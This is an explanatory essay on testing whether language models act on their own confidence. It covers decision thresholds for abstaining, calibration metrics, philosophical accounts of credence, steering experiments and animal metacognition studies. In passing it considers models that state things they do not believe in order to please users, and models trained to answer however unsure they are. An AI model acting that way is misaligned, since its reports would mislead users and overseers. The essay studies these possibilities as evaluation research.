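# Testing whether an AI system acts on its own uncertainty

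## Accurate confidence and confidence that guides action

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The simplest way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to ask it for the probability that the answer is right. Philosophers call a degree of belief, usually expressed as a number from 0 to 1, a credence. On dispositional accounts of belief, a credence is whatever guides behaviour, so a reported probability can be accurate without being the model's own credence. Establishing that it is the model's credence also requires testing whether the number affects what the model does.

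A model's reported confidence can be accurate without affecting its decision to answer. Suppose someone asks a model what year the Forth Bridge in Scotland opened, and it correctly answers 1890 and reports 60% confidence. That figure may be accurate, in that over thousands of questions the model may be right on six in ten of the answers it gives with 60% confidence. But it would have given the same answer in the same way if its confidence had been 5% or 99%, and however serious a mistake would be.

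Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and "I don't know" scores 0. At confidence c, an answer scores c − (1 − c)λ on average, which is positive only when c is above λ/(1 + λ). That value is the decision threshold, the confidence at which a system should switch from one action to another. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) judges models against it. At 60% confidence, answering beats "I don't know" on average as long as the penalty is below 1.5 points. With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 90%, and an answer at 60% loses 3 points on average. The Forth Bridge model never stops answering, whereas a system with a credence of 0.6 that aimed for a high score would stop once the penalty passed 1.5.

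The case is a simplification, though real models come close to it. Wang and colleagues raised the penalty in their prompts as far as 100 and saw hardly any change in how often models declined to answer. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, tested 20 current models and found that more accurate models did not reliably make better decisions about when to answer. By contrast, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, could predict most choices of the strongest models they tested from a single inferred degree of belief. The description may therefore fit some models and not others, and we can only find out which by testing them.

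### Why calibration cannot detect the problem

Confidence is calibrated when it matches the frequency of success, so that answers given at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. If c is the confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write the condition as Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value p of c. A calibration test therefore needs two inputs per question, a confidence score and a judgment of whether the answer is correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, count this as a practical advantage because most benchmarks already supply both. In the Forth Bridge case it is the problem, because neither input records what the model did with its confidence.

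Discrimination, a separate quality, is how well the confidence scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes it as the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Ties usually count as half, and a score of 0.5 is chance.

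A ten-question example can show how accurate confidence differs from confidence that guides action. A model answers six questions correctly and four incorrectly, and the table gives three sets of confidence numbers it might have attached to its answers. The ten questions stand for thousands in the same proportions, since calibration concerns long-run frequencies. Calibration error is the gap between confidence and the share of correct answers, averaged over groups of answers with the same confidence. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better.

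| Confidence on the ten answers | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 95% on the six right answers, 85% on the four wrong ones | 37 points | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 80% on five answers (four right), 40% on the other five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

The numbers in the first row are perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out mistakes, since all 24 pairs are ties. Those in the second row pick out every mistake, but they are so inflated that answers given 85% confidence are never right. Those in the third row are both calibrated and informative, since the right answer has higher confidence than the wrong one in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2.

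Even good scores on both calibration and AUROC are weak evidence of what a confidence estimate is based on. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate confidence estimates, simulates an estimator that ignores the answers and reports only how easy each question is. This estimator has no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.83.

Suppose two models both have the numbers in the third row and can decline to answer. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 2 and declining earns 0, so the threshold for answering is two-thirds confidence. Model A answers the five questions at 80% and declines the five at 40%. It gets four right and one wrong, for a total of 2 points. Model B, like the model in the Forth Bridge example, doesn't decline. It gets six right and four wrong, for a total of minus 2. If the experimenter collected the answers and confidence numbers beforehand,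 with no option to decline, the two models have the same calibration error, AUROC and Brier score.

Ordinary benchmarks also obscure the difference between having accurate confidence and acting on it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most of them give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Guessing can therefore only raise a model's score, so a model that used its credences perfectly would answer every question, as would a model that ignored them. Answering every question is evidence that a model ignores its credences only if a wrong answer scores lower than "I don't know".

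Confidence can also guide action without being accurate. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, observe that a decision-maker may hold miscalibrated beliefs in good faith. For example, a model might report 90% confidence where it is right 60% of the time, and answer or decline strictly by the reported number. That model is poorly calibrated but does act on its confidence. Yamin and colleagues call a reported probability action-guiding when the probability of each action shifts systematically as the reported number changes. The overconfident model meets that condition and needs more accurate numbers, whereas Model B does not meet it and needs its choices to depend on the numbers it reports.

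An operator can make that connection from outside the model. A few lines of code around Model B could withhold every answer below the threshold, so that users would receive the same answers as from Model A. *BAS* (2026) proposes a "Behavioral Alignment Score" that rates confidence in a similar way. It assumes a decision-maker with a given tolerance for risk, who releases or withholds each answer based on the reported confidence, and it scores how well that policy would do. This is a sensible measure of how useful the reported confidence is to a user, but the policy is based on that number and not on the model's own choices, so Models A and B would score the same.

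### The kinds of confidence signal

The 60% in the running case came from asking the model. Other methods could have given a different figure for the same answer, so whoever designs a test has to specify which figure it is about.

Log-probability confidence uses the probability that a model assigns, at each step of generating text, to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, the experimenter can read off the probability of the chosen option. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did this just after the word "Answer:" in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. For a longer answer, the experimenter multiplies the token probabilities, which makes longer answers less probable. Researchers often correct for this by taking the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens. A harder problem is that the same answer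 can be worded in several ways, such as "1890", "In 1890" and "It opened in 1890", and its probability is split between them.

Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states when asked, as a number or a phrase. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its own earlier answer and had it choose among ten equal confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The method works on almost any task and needs no access to the model's internals. However, its results depend on how the prompt is phrased, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that it does not separate whether the model has information about its own uncertainty from whether it puts that information into words accurately.

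An experimenter can measure agreement across repeated samples just by asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and taking the share of answers that match. If three out of five answers are "1890", agreement is 60%. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the precision of this measure depends on the number of samples. The scale is therefore coarse, and five samples allow only steps of 20 percentage points.

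A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict something, such as whether an answer is right, from a language model's activations, the numbers the language model computes while producing its output. A probe may find information that never appears in the text. But researchers train it on answers they have already marked right or wrong, and Yamin and colleagues caution that such labels bring in outside information, which makes it harder to interpret the probe's output as the language model's belief.

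The last kind of confidence score is one that researchers have corrected outside the model. For example, Kumaran and colleagues rescaled log-probability confidence with a constant fitted on 1,000 separate questions.

These signals can disagree, which limits what any one test can show. The Forth Bridge model might report 60% while assigning a probability of 0.97 to the text "1890", and its readiness to answer might follow the 0.97. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own experiment, a model's internal probability may fit its choices better than its stated one. A negative result therefore counts only against the signal the experimenter measured, and another signal may still guide the model's choices.

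### The behaviours in which uncertainty could show

Abstention, declining to answer a question the model could have answered, is the easiest behaviour to score, but a model that is 60% confident can act on its doubt in other ways. It could hedge by saying "probably 1890". It could ask whether the user means the railway bridge or the Forth Road Bridge, which opened in 1964. It could search the web or call another tool. A reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, could also think for longer or backtrack, for instance by proposing 1887 and then rejecting it because that is the date of the second Tay Bridge.

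The appropriate response depends on what the uncertainty is about. Lin and colleagues match ambiguity in a request with a clarifying question, missing knowledge with a search or a handover to someone else, and an unreliable tool with a repeated query or a check against another source. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense instead recommend abstention for ambiguity, so it is not settled which response fits which kind of uncertainty. A single confidence number is not enough to identify the right response. The absence of one behaviour also proves little, because a model that is unsure which bridge the user means, for example, has good reason to ask but little reason to search.

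Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense count hedges and refusals as confidence signals in their own right. That is reasonable from the point of view of a user, who reads a hedge as a sign of doubt. But in a test of how confidence affects behavior, it makes the result circular, because if refusal is the measure of low confidence, then low confidence leads to refusal by definition.

The other confusion is over whether the model or the software around it is acting on uncertainty. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that use uncertainty to control what happens next, rather than only to score finished output. In several of these methods, a separate program measures how widely the model's probabilities or sampled answers spread, and starts a search or a longer stretch of reasoning if the spread exceeds a preset limit. The combined system then acts on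 uncertainty, but the model inside it may be just like the one in the Forth Bridge case. Other methods train the model to make the decision itself, and only with these is the behaviour evidence about whether the model uses its own confidence.

### The question and the order of work

Psychologists divide metacognition, the capacity to assess and regulate one's own thinking, into monitoring and control. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division to language models. Calibration and discrimination measure monitoring. The question about the Forth Bridge model concerns control: does a given confidence signal function as a credence, above all by affecting what the model does? A functional-role test is an experiment meant to answer this question.

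The experimenter must first define what would count as acting on uncertainty, because any behaviour can pass for rational if the agent's preferences can be described freely enough. Yamin and colleagues rule this out by requiring that preferences depend only on the action and the true state of the world, not on every detail of the situation. The experimenter then measures the model's confidence signal before offering it any choice, so that the option to decline cannot affect the result. This step is called pre-decisional measurement. Next, the experimenter offers the choice on the same questions, and afterwards varies the stakes and the signal itself, both of which should affect the choice.

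Kumaran and colleagues followed most of this order in their experiment. In the first phase, they asked each model 1,000 four-option questions and recorded its confidence. In the second, they added a fifth option, to abstain. In the third, they changed the signal in one model by activation steering, adding a chosen vector to the model's internal activations while it ran. In the fourth, they told models to abstain below a stated confidence and moved that threshold from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The only part of the running case they did not vary was the penalty for a mistake. Telling a model to abstain below 80% gives it a threshold that it would otherwise have to work out from the penalty.

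Researchers must also rule out other explanations before judging the result. A model may decline questions that look hard or touch on certain topics, and those questions may also tend to get low confidence. Abstention and confidence would then move together even if neither influenced the other. Kumaran and colleagues therefore compared confidence with question difficulty, the availability of relevant outside text and features of the wording as predictors of abstention. The conclusion applies only to the signal, behaviour and model tested. For example, a model whose log-probabilities govern its refusals may still search the web as often when it states 60% confidence as when it states 95%.

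## What makes a credence the system's own

Experiments on a model's actions can only show whether a confidence number is its credence if credence is connected to action. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed that the degree of a belief is roughly how far a person is prepared to act on it. He rejected the idea that it is the strength of a feeling, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take most for granted.

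Ramsey's example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one road is probably right and could cross the fields to ask someone. The surer he is, the shorter the distance he will walk to ask. Let r be the value of taking the right road, w the value of taking the wrong one, and f(d) the disadvantage of walking a distance d. Asking gets him r − f(d). Not asking gets him pr + (1 − p)w on average, where p is his credence. At the greatest distance he would walk, the two are equal, so p = 1 − f(d)/(r − w). If the right road is worth 10 more than the wrong one and the longest walk he would accept has a disadvantage of 4, his credence is 0.6.

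A bet measures the same thing more directly. Someone who would pay at most 60p for a ticket worth £1 if the Forth Bridge opened in 1890 has a credence of about 0.6 that it did. Ramsey thought this method basically sound but inexact, because an extra pound matters less to a rich person, some people enjoy or dislike betting, and the offer of a bet may change the person's opinion. *The Interference Problem for the Betting Interpretation of Degrees of Belief* (Eriksson and Rabinowicz, 2013) develops a related problem. A person's credence in a proposition can differ from her credence that it would be true if she bet on it. For example, she may be 90% confident of sleeping well tonight but refuse a large bet on it because the bet would keep her awake. This problem doesn't arise for the Forth Bridge, because a bet can't change when it opened. But an offer made to a language model becomes part of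 the text from which it computes its answer, so the offer could still change the confidence it is supposed to measure.

### Dispositions, causal roles and interpretations

Dispositionalists extend Ramsey's idea well beyond bets. They hold that believing something means being disposed to act and react as if it were true in a wide range of situations. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, defends a version that covers feelings and inferences as well as behaviour. In his example, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will say so if asked, refuse to wear them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. Each disposition holds only if nothing interferes. A tactful person, for example, may say nothing to the friend. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Extraverts have brains that make them sociable,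 but being an extravert means having the pattern of behaviour and experience, not the brain state that causes it.

Schwitzgebel thinks that full belief also involves conscious experience, so for machines he defines a reduced notion, belief*, that doesn't. A model has the belief* that P if it consistently affirms P when asked, often brings up P where it is relevant, rarely denies P or claims ignorance of it, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and remains stable unless it receives contrary evidence. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He doubted that models of the time had any belief* on that subject, though they did much better on common knowledge such as the capital of France. His conditions are for outright belief,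 and a version for credence would require a model with 60% confidence to differ from one with 95% confidence in many behaviors besides the number it states.

Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what produces it, how it interacts with other states and what it causes. Keeling and Street (2024) explain in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that this is the simplest way to make sense of the idea that a brain and a computer could both have credences, since very different materials can play the same causal role.

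Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system with sufficiently complex behaviour has beliefs and desires if they best explain that behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein write in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that, on this view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals.

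These accounts can disagree about the Forth Bridge model. Suppose its choices about when to answer, ask and search all fit a credence of 0.6, but a separate process with no effect on those choices produces the 60% it reports. An interpretationist would say that the model has a credence of 0.6 and reports it correctly. A functionalist would look for the internal state that causes the choices, and might accept the reported number as a measure of that state but not as the state itself. If the choices fitted a credence of 0.95, or no credence at all, neither would accept 60% as the model's credence. Both accounts therefore require at least that the reported number fit what the model does.

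Language models may not behave consistently enough to meet that requirement. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, because a small change in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. The other is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and changes its statements to suit that goal without changing its beliefs. Either reply makes credences harder to test. If each conversation is a new agent, an experimenter can't compare confidence measured in one conversation with a choice made in another. And if a model says things it doesn't believe to please the user, its stated confidence is poor evidence of its credence.

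### Conditions for a belief-like representation

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) doubt that behaviour alone can reveal what a model believes. An economist can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. However, researchers can read and alter everything inside a model, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, and set out four conditions, each a matter of degree, for calling it belief-like.

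Their accuracy condition requires the representation to be mostly right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because the representation could be tracking another property that often coincides with truth, such as being widely believed. In earlier work, they took a published method for reading beliefs from activations and added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to the data. The method's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

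Coherence requires credences to at least approximately obey the laws of probability and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded. Uniformity requires the same method of reading the representation to work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic condition. A model might represent truth differently in each domain, but then researchers could not know where to look for its belief about a new sentence.

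The remaining condition, use, is the closest to Ramsey's view of belief. It requires that the model "tend to use the identified representations in a role appropriate for belief" when it computes next-token probabilities or produces text. Finding the information in the activations with a probe doesn't establish this, since the model might compute the information without using it. Herrmann and Levinstein expect a model that uses its beliefs to perform better at any task when true beliefs replace false ones.

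A researcher can test whether a model uses the representation by changing it and checking whether the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true or false. They altered the activations that seemed to represent truth, so that a true statement was represented as false, and compared the probabilities of the replies "True" and "False" before and after. A systematic drop in performance after such changes is evidence that the model was using the representation.

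Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. If a researcher changes a model's representation of the word "People" from plural to singular, the probability that "is" comes next should rise. But a change in belief has no single correct effect on behaviour, because the effect depends on the model's goal. True beliefs help both an honest speaker and a liar, though the two say opposite things. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that there is no comprehensive test of use across tasks and domains. Yamin and colleagues have since given the use condition a statistical form.

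Making accuracy a condition of belief is odd, since a gambler with terrible judgement still has credences, and on Ramsey's account they are the ones he bets on. Herrmann and Levinstein give two reasons for the condition. True beliefs would help explain why models perform well, and an interpreter needs a starting assumption, just as someone learning an unknown language assumes that its speakers are usually right about whether it is raining. They add that once researchers can reliably identify true beliefs, they can use the same method to find false ones. This suggests that accuracy mainly helps researchers find the representation, and that the system's use of the representation makes it a belief.

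### Reading credence from output probabilities

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define credence without any reference to choices. Their Minimal Assent Connection starts from the question "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities of every reply that assents, such as "yes", "yeah" and "sure", to get as(p). The probabilities of the replies that dissent add up to ds(p). The model's credence is then

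cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Dividing by the total probability of assent and dissent excludes replies that do neither, such as a statement that an AI can't discuss the matter. Suppose someone asks whether the Forth Bridge opened in 1890, and the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "yes", 0.04 to other forms of assent, 0.26 to "no", 0.06 to other forms of dissent and 0.20 to everything else. Its credence is 0.48/0.80, or 0.60. Hofweber and colleagues offer a simpler approximation that counts only "yes" and "no", which here gives 0.44/0.70, or about 0.63.

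They leave replies such as "I am quite sure that p" out of the definition. A model should express certainty only when its credence is high, and counting such replies would make it harder to check whether it does. They also limit the definition to "revealed belief", because it would give the wrong result for a model that could lie. They don't think every model with output probabilities has beliefs, because in their view belief has truth as its standard of correctness. A model trained only to predict text generally has no states with that standard, but further training that rewards truthful answers may provide it.

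The formula applies to any proposition and requires only asking the model the question, but it measures a tendency to say yes. Hofweber and colleagues themselves write that a stronger belief is harder to give up in the face of new evidence, and the formula doesn't guarantee this. A model could assign 0.99 to "yes" and switch to "no" at the first objection. Experiments are needed to find out whether the ratio predicts resistance to counterevidence, and whether it predicts abstention.

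Keeling and Street consider the same ratio and reject it. It excludes words such as "probably" and "unsure", even though these express an attitude to the proposition just as "yes" and "no" do. Including them would leave no obvious way to combine, say, a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one number. Hofweber and colleagues partly answer this by treating "I am quite sure that p" as an assertion of p plus a comment on the speaker's state of mind. That works less well for "probably p", which doesn't contain a plain assertion that p. Keeling and Street also object that "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can yield different probabilities, with no reason to prefer either wording.

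Keeling and Street's wider conclusion is that language models plausibly have credences, though this is unproven, and that the usual ways of measuring them may be inaccurate even if they exist. A model's stated confidence depends partly on chance, because software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Agreement across repeated answers depends on settings that the user chooses, such as temperature, which makes the probabilities more or less even. If a model has only two possible answers, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, the favoured answer comes up about 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and about 55% of the time at 2. The model's credence presumably doesn't change when the user changes a setting. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, but say there is still no positive reason to think that the frequency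 of an answer reveals a credence.

If a model's choices depended on one of these measures and not on the others, that would be a reason to treat that measure as its credence. Keeling and Street note that someone who attributed credences from behaviour alone would point to consistent choices, whereas researchers had been relying on reports and answer frequencies. Smolin and Wilder do provide evidence from choices. They found that one inferred degree of belief predicts most of a strong model's choices, though this doesn't identify the internal state responsible.

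### Believing without acting

The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argue against defining credence through bets, as de Finetti did, or through preferences more generally, as Ramsey, David Lewis and others did. They give the example of a Zen monk who has credences but no preferences. He may think that rain is likely without caring about rain, money or anything else, so no choice of his would reveal his credence. They conclude that the best theory of rational belief and decision should treat "degree of belief" as a primitive concept, one that isn't defined in other terms.

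A dispositionalist can reply that dispositions are conditional. The monk would take an umbrella if he came to care about staying dry, just as a glass that nobody drops is still fragile. Giving the monk preferences might also change his beliefs, which weakens this reply, but testing doesn't depend on the reply. A theory that takes credence as primitive still uses it to explain decisions, so actions are evidence of credence even if they don't define it. If a model acts on a number, that is evidence that the number is its credence, but failing to act on it is evidence against this only if the model had a goal that the number was relevant to.

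Some agents have preferences but can't act on them. A paralysed person can believe that the room is on fire without being able to leave. Schwitzgebel calls the absence of action in such cases "excused" and thinks that most people would still attribute the belief. They might do the same for the beings Galen Strawson imagined, which have thoughts and feelings about the weather but no capacity to act. Schwitzgebel contrasts these cases with someone who feels passionately confident that something is true but, without any excuse, has no inclination to say it or act on it. He thinks intuitions about whether this person believes it are unclear or diverge.

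Language models often have an excuse for not acting on their uncertainty. A multiple-choice test may have no option to decline, and ordinary benchmarks give a model no reason to use one. An agent may also be unwilling to act, like the tactful friend who keeps quiet about the dungarees, and training might similarly lead a model to answer every question however unsure it was. An experimenter can test this by looking for another behaviour that the training didn't suppress, such as searching the web before answering. If the model has the means and a reason to act on its doubt and still doesn't do so in any way, it no longer has an excuse. The paralysed person's experiences are a reason to attribute the belief in the absence of behaviour. A model's excuse shows only that it could have a hidden credence, so evidence that it does have one would have to come from elsewhere, such as its activations.

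### Why one choice does not reveal a credence

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, called belief and desire "correlative dispositional states". To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true, and to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A choice is therefore evidence about a person's beliefs and desires together. Someone who refuses to cross a frozen lake may think the ice is thin, or may be almost sure it is thick but very afraid of drowning.

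The same problem can remain even over a series of choices. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and the Forth Bridge model answers until the penalty for an error reaches 1.5 points. If it weighs gained and lost points equally, its credence is 0.6. But perhaps training has made it so averse to errors that it counts every lost point as six. The table gives the average value of answering for each combination of credence and aversion.

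| Penalty | Credence 0.6, a lost point counts once | Credence 0.9, a lost point counts six times | Choice in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | Answer |
| 1.5 | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | Indifferent |
| 2 | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 | 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3 | Decline |

The two combinations lead to the same choice at every penalty, so further trials with this question would not distinguish them, but a bet on a fair coin would. If a win earns 1 point and a loss deducts the penalty, a model that counts lost points once should accept any penalty below 1 point, while a model that counts them six times should refuse any penalty above a sixth of a point. The experimenter can then use the aversion measured with the coin to work out the model's credence about the bridge.

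Ramsey's solution was similar. He started with a proposition that the person believed to degree one-half and didn't care about for its own sake, used it to measure the value of different outcomes, and then used those values to measure other credences. Leonard Savage later proved a general result, which Keeling and Street summarise. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), those preferences fix a single set of credences and a set of utilities whose zero point and unit are arbitrary.

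A model's choices may not satisfy those axioms. The coin test also assumes that the model is as averse to losing a bet as to getting a fact wrong. If training has made it especially averse to factual errors, the test's result will be misleading. An experimenter can check for this by repeating the measurement with questions whose answers the model should know depend on chance, such as the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with stated contents.

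### Three grades of evidence

There are three grades of evidence that a signal functions as a credence. The weakest is that the signal predicts action. For example, a model might decline more often when its confidence is low. But the signal may only be correlated with the action, without causing it.

The evidence is stronger if the action changes when an experimenter changes the signal. If lowering a model's internal confidence signal from 0.6 to 0.3 on the same question makes it decline to answer more often, the change has had a causal effect. But the change may have directly made the model more likely to say "I don't know", without affecting its view of the answer.

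The strongest grade requires the action to change correctly when the stakes change. With the usual scoring, a model with a credence of 0.6 should stop answering when the penalty passes 1.5 points, and one with a credence of 0.8 should keep answering until the penalty passes 4 points. A model that simply refused below a fixed level of confidence wouldn't show this pattern, because it would ignore the penalty. The pattern also supplies much of what Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition lacks, because setting the payoffs gives the model a known goal by which its responses can be judged correct.

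Even if a model responds to the stakes, it could be relying on another signal that usually agrees with the measured one. The most convincing experiment would therefore change both the signal and the stakes. Lowering the signal from 0.6 to 0.3 should lower the penalty at which the model stops answering from 1.5 points to about 0.43. A change that just makes the model refuse more often is unlikely to match such predictions across many starting values.

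Reporting 60% confidence is not enough to show that a model has acted on a credence of 0.6, even if the report is itself an action. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that producing text can count as action, since a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires. But if the report alone were enough, every reported number would be a credence and the criterion would exclude nothing. It would even include a model that had only learned to imitate the numbers a well-calibrated person gives, a possibility that Keeling and Street take from the technical literature.

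A report can still be evidence of credence if something depends on it. Suppose a model earns 1 − (1 − x)² points for reporting confidence x when its answer is right, and 1 − x² when it is wrong. With a credence of 0.6, it earns 0.76 points on average by reporting 60% and only 0.67 by reporting 90%. If the rule changes to x points for a right answer and 1 − x for a wrong one, the best report is 100%, although the credence is still 0.6. A model that changed its report in this way would be acting on its credence of 0.6, not on the 100% it stated.

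A stated number can also affect the model's later output, because a language model computes each new token from the text so far, including its own words. An experimenter could change "60%" to "20%" and see whether the model then declines to answer or searches the web. If it does, the number has influenced a separate action, though the model may be treating it like a figure someone else supplied.

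## Designing a test and ruling out other explanations

To test whether a model acts on its confidence, an experimenter has to choose a confidence signal, an action, a payoff and a set of controls, and decide whether to measure the signal and the action in one conversation or two. Psychologists who study animals faced most of these choices earlier, because animals can't report their confidence and the psychologists had to infer it from behaviour.

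### Signal, action, payoff and context

The signal has to vary from question to question. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 31B to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 on a set of multiple-choice questions. More than 98% of the ratings were 100. Kumaran excluded them because no analysis could show that a choice depended on a number that rarely changed.

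The action has to be separate from both the answer and the confidence report. Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, lists four requirements for a laboratory test. The subject must do a task that the experimenter can score, such as answering questions. Its performance must vary. It must also do something else that could reflect monitoring of that performance, such as skipping questions. Finally, the experimenter must check whether the two are correlated, for example whether the subject skips the questions it would have got wrong. Hampton adds that this check is most powerful when the experimenter controls what the subject knows. With a language model, one could ask when an invented bridge opened, give the date in half of the prompts, and see whether the model declines to answer more often when the date is missing.

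The payoff has to put the decision threshold within the model's range of confidence. With the usual scoring, a threshold of t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Suppose a model's confidence ranges from 55% to 95%. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, so the model would answer everything even if it used its confidence perfectly. A penalty of 4 raises the threshold to 80%, so the model should sometimes answer and sometimes decline.

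If the experimenter measures confidence and offers the choice in the same conversation, the model can read its own "60%" and choose to match it. Separate conversations avoid this, but the model may then have a different answer in mind. For example, its confidence in the answer 1890 doesn't explain why it declined if it would now have answered 1887. Kumaran addressed this by showing the model its earlier answer in a second stage and asking whether to commit to it, so that a fictitious user would see it, or replace it with "I don't know". For reasoning models, the second stage also included the earlier reasoning, which may contain written doubts that the model could act on.

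### Measuring confidence before the choice

Kumaran's first stage measured confidence before the model decided whether to abstain. The model answered and rated its confidence without being told that it could later abstain.

Suppose instead that a model declines half of all questions at random, and the experimenter asks for its confidence afterwards. It might report 30% whenever it has just declined and 80% whenever it has just answered, because those numbers fit what it has already written. The reported confidence would then predict abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, even though it did not influence any choice.

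Log-probabilities have a similar problem if the answer options include abstaining. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 0.60 when it has to answer. If "I don't know" is added and gets half of the probability, B may fall to 0.30 with no change in the evidence for B. Low confidence in B would then correlate with abstention because the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

Even confidence measured beforehand may not be an estimate of correctness. Kumaran found that, across eight combinations of model and question set, confidence on a labelled scale predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. For log-probability confidence, the difference was near zero or negative in seven of the eight combinations.

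A gap like this can appear even when a model uses its confidence exactly as it should. Model A does so in the ten-question example at the start, yet its confidence predicts its choices with an AUROC of 1.00 and correctness with only 0.71. Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that log-probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention but was close to chance at predicting correctness. If it had contained further evidence about the answer, it should have predicted both. Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence mainly measures how ready the model is to commit to its answer.

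Varying the stakes can help separate that readiness from a credence. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. Acceptance depends on the stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts. An experimenter can therefore describe a different penalty and ask for confidence again. If a system is 60% confident that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890, it should report 60% whether a mistake loses 1 point or 9. If it reports 20% at the higher penalty, the number at least partly reflects a decision about whether to answer.

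### Opt-out and waiting-time tests in animals

In 1995, the psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues published the first report of metacognition in another species, a bottlenose dolphin. As Hampton describes the experiment, the dolphin pressed a left paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and a right paddle for any lower tone, down to 1,200 Hz. The experimenters then added a third paddle, which replaced the current tone with an easy one. The dolphin rarely pressed it after low tones but pressed it more often as the tones approached 2,100 Hz, where it made the most mistakes. Smith, Shields and Washburn (2004) developed the view that animals in such tests respond to a feeling of uncertainty in *The comparative psychology of uncertainty monitoring and metacognition*.

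In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, Hampton (2001) tested memory instead. On two-thirds of trials the monkeys could take a memory test or decline it, and on the rest they had to take it. As Crystal (2019) explains, a monkey that can tell whether it remembers will decline when it has forgotten, so it should be more accurate on tests it chooses to take than on tests it is forced to take.

Other experiments ensure that the animal decides before it learns of the safe option. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* describes a task in which monkeys watched moving dots and judged whether they were drifting left or right. On a random half of trials, a third target appeared during the delay after the dots had gone, and choosing it guaranteed a smaller drink of juice. *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*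 simulated this design with a safe reward worth 0.7 of the full one, so the safe option was best whenever confidence was below 70%.

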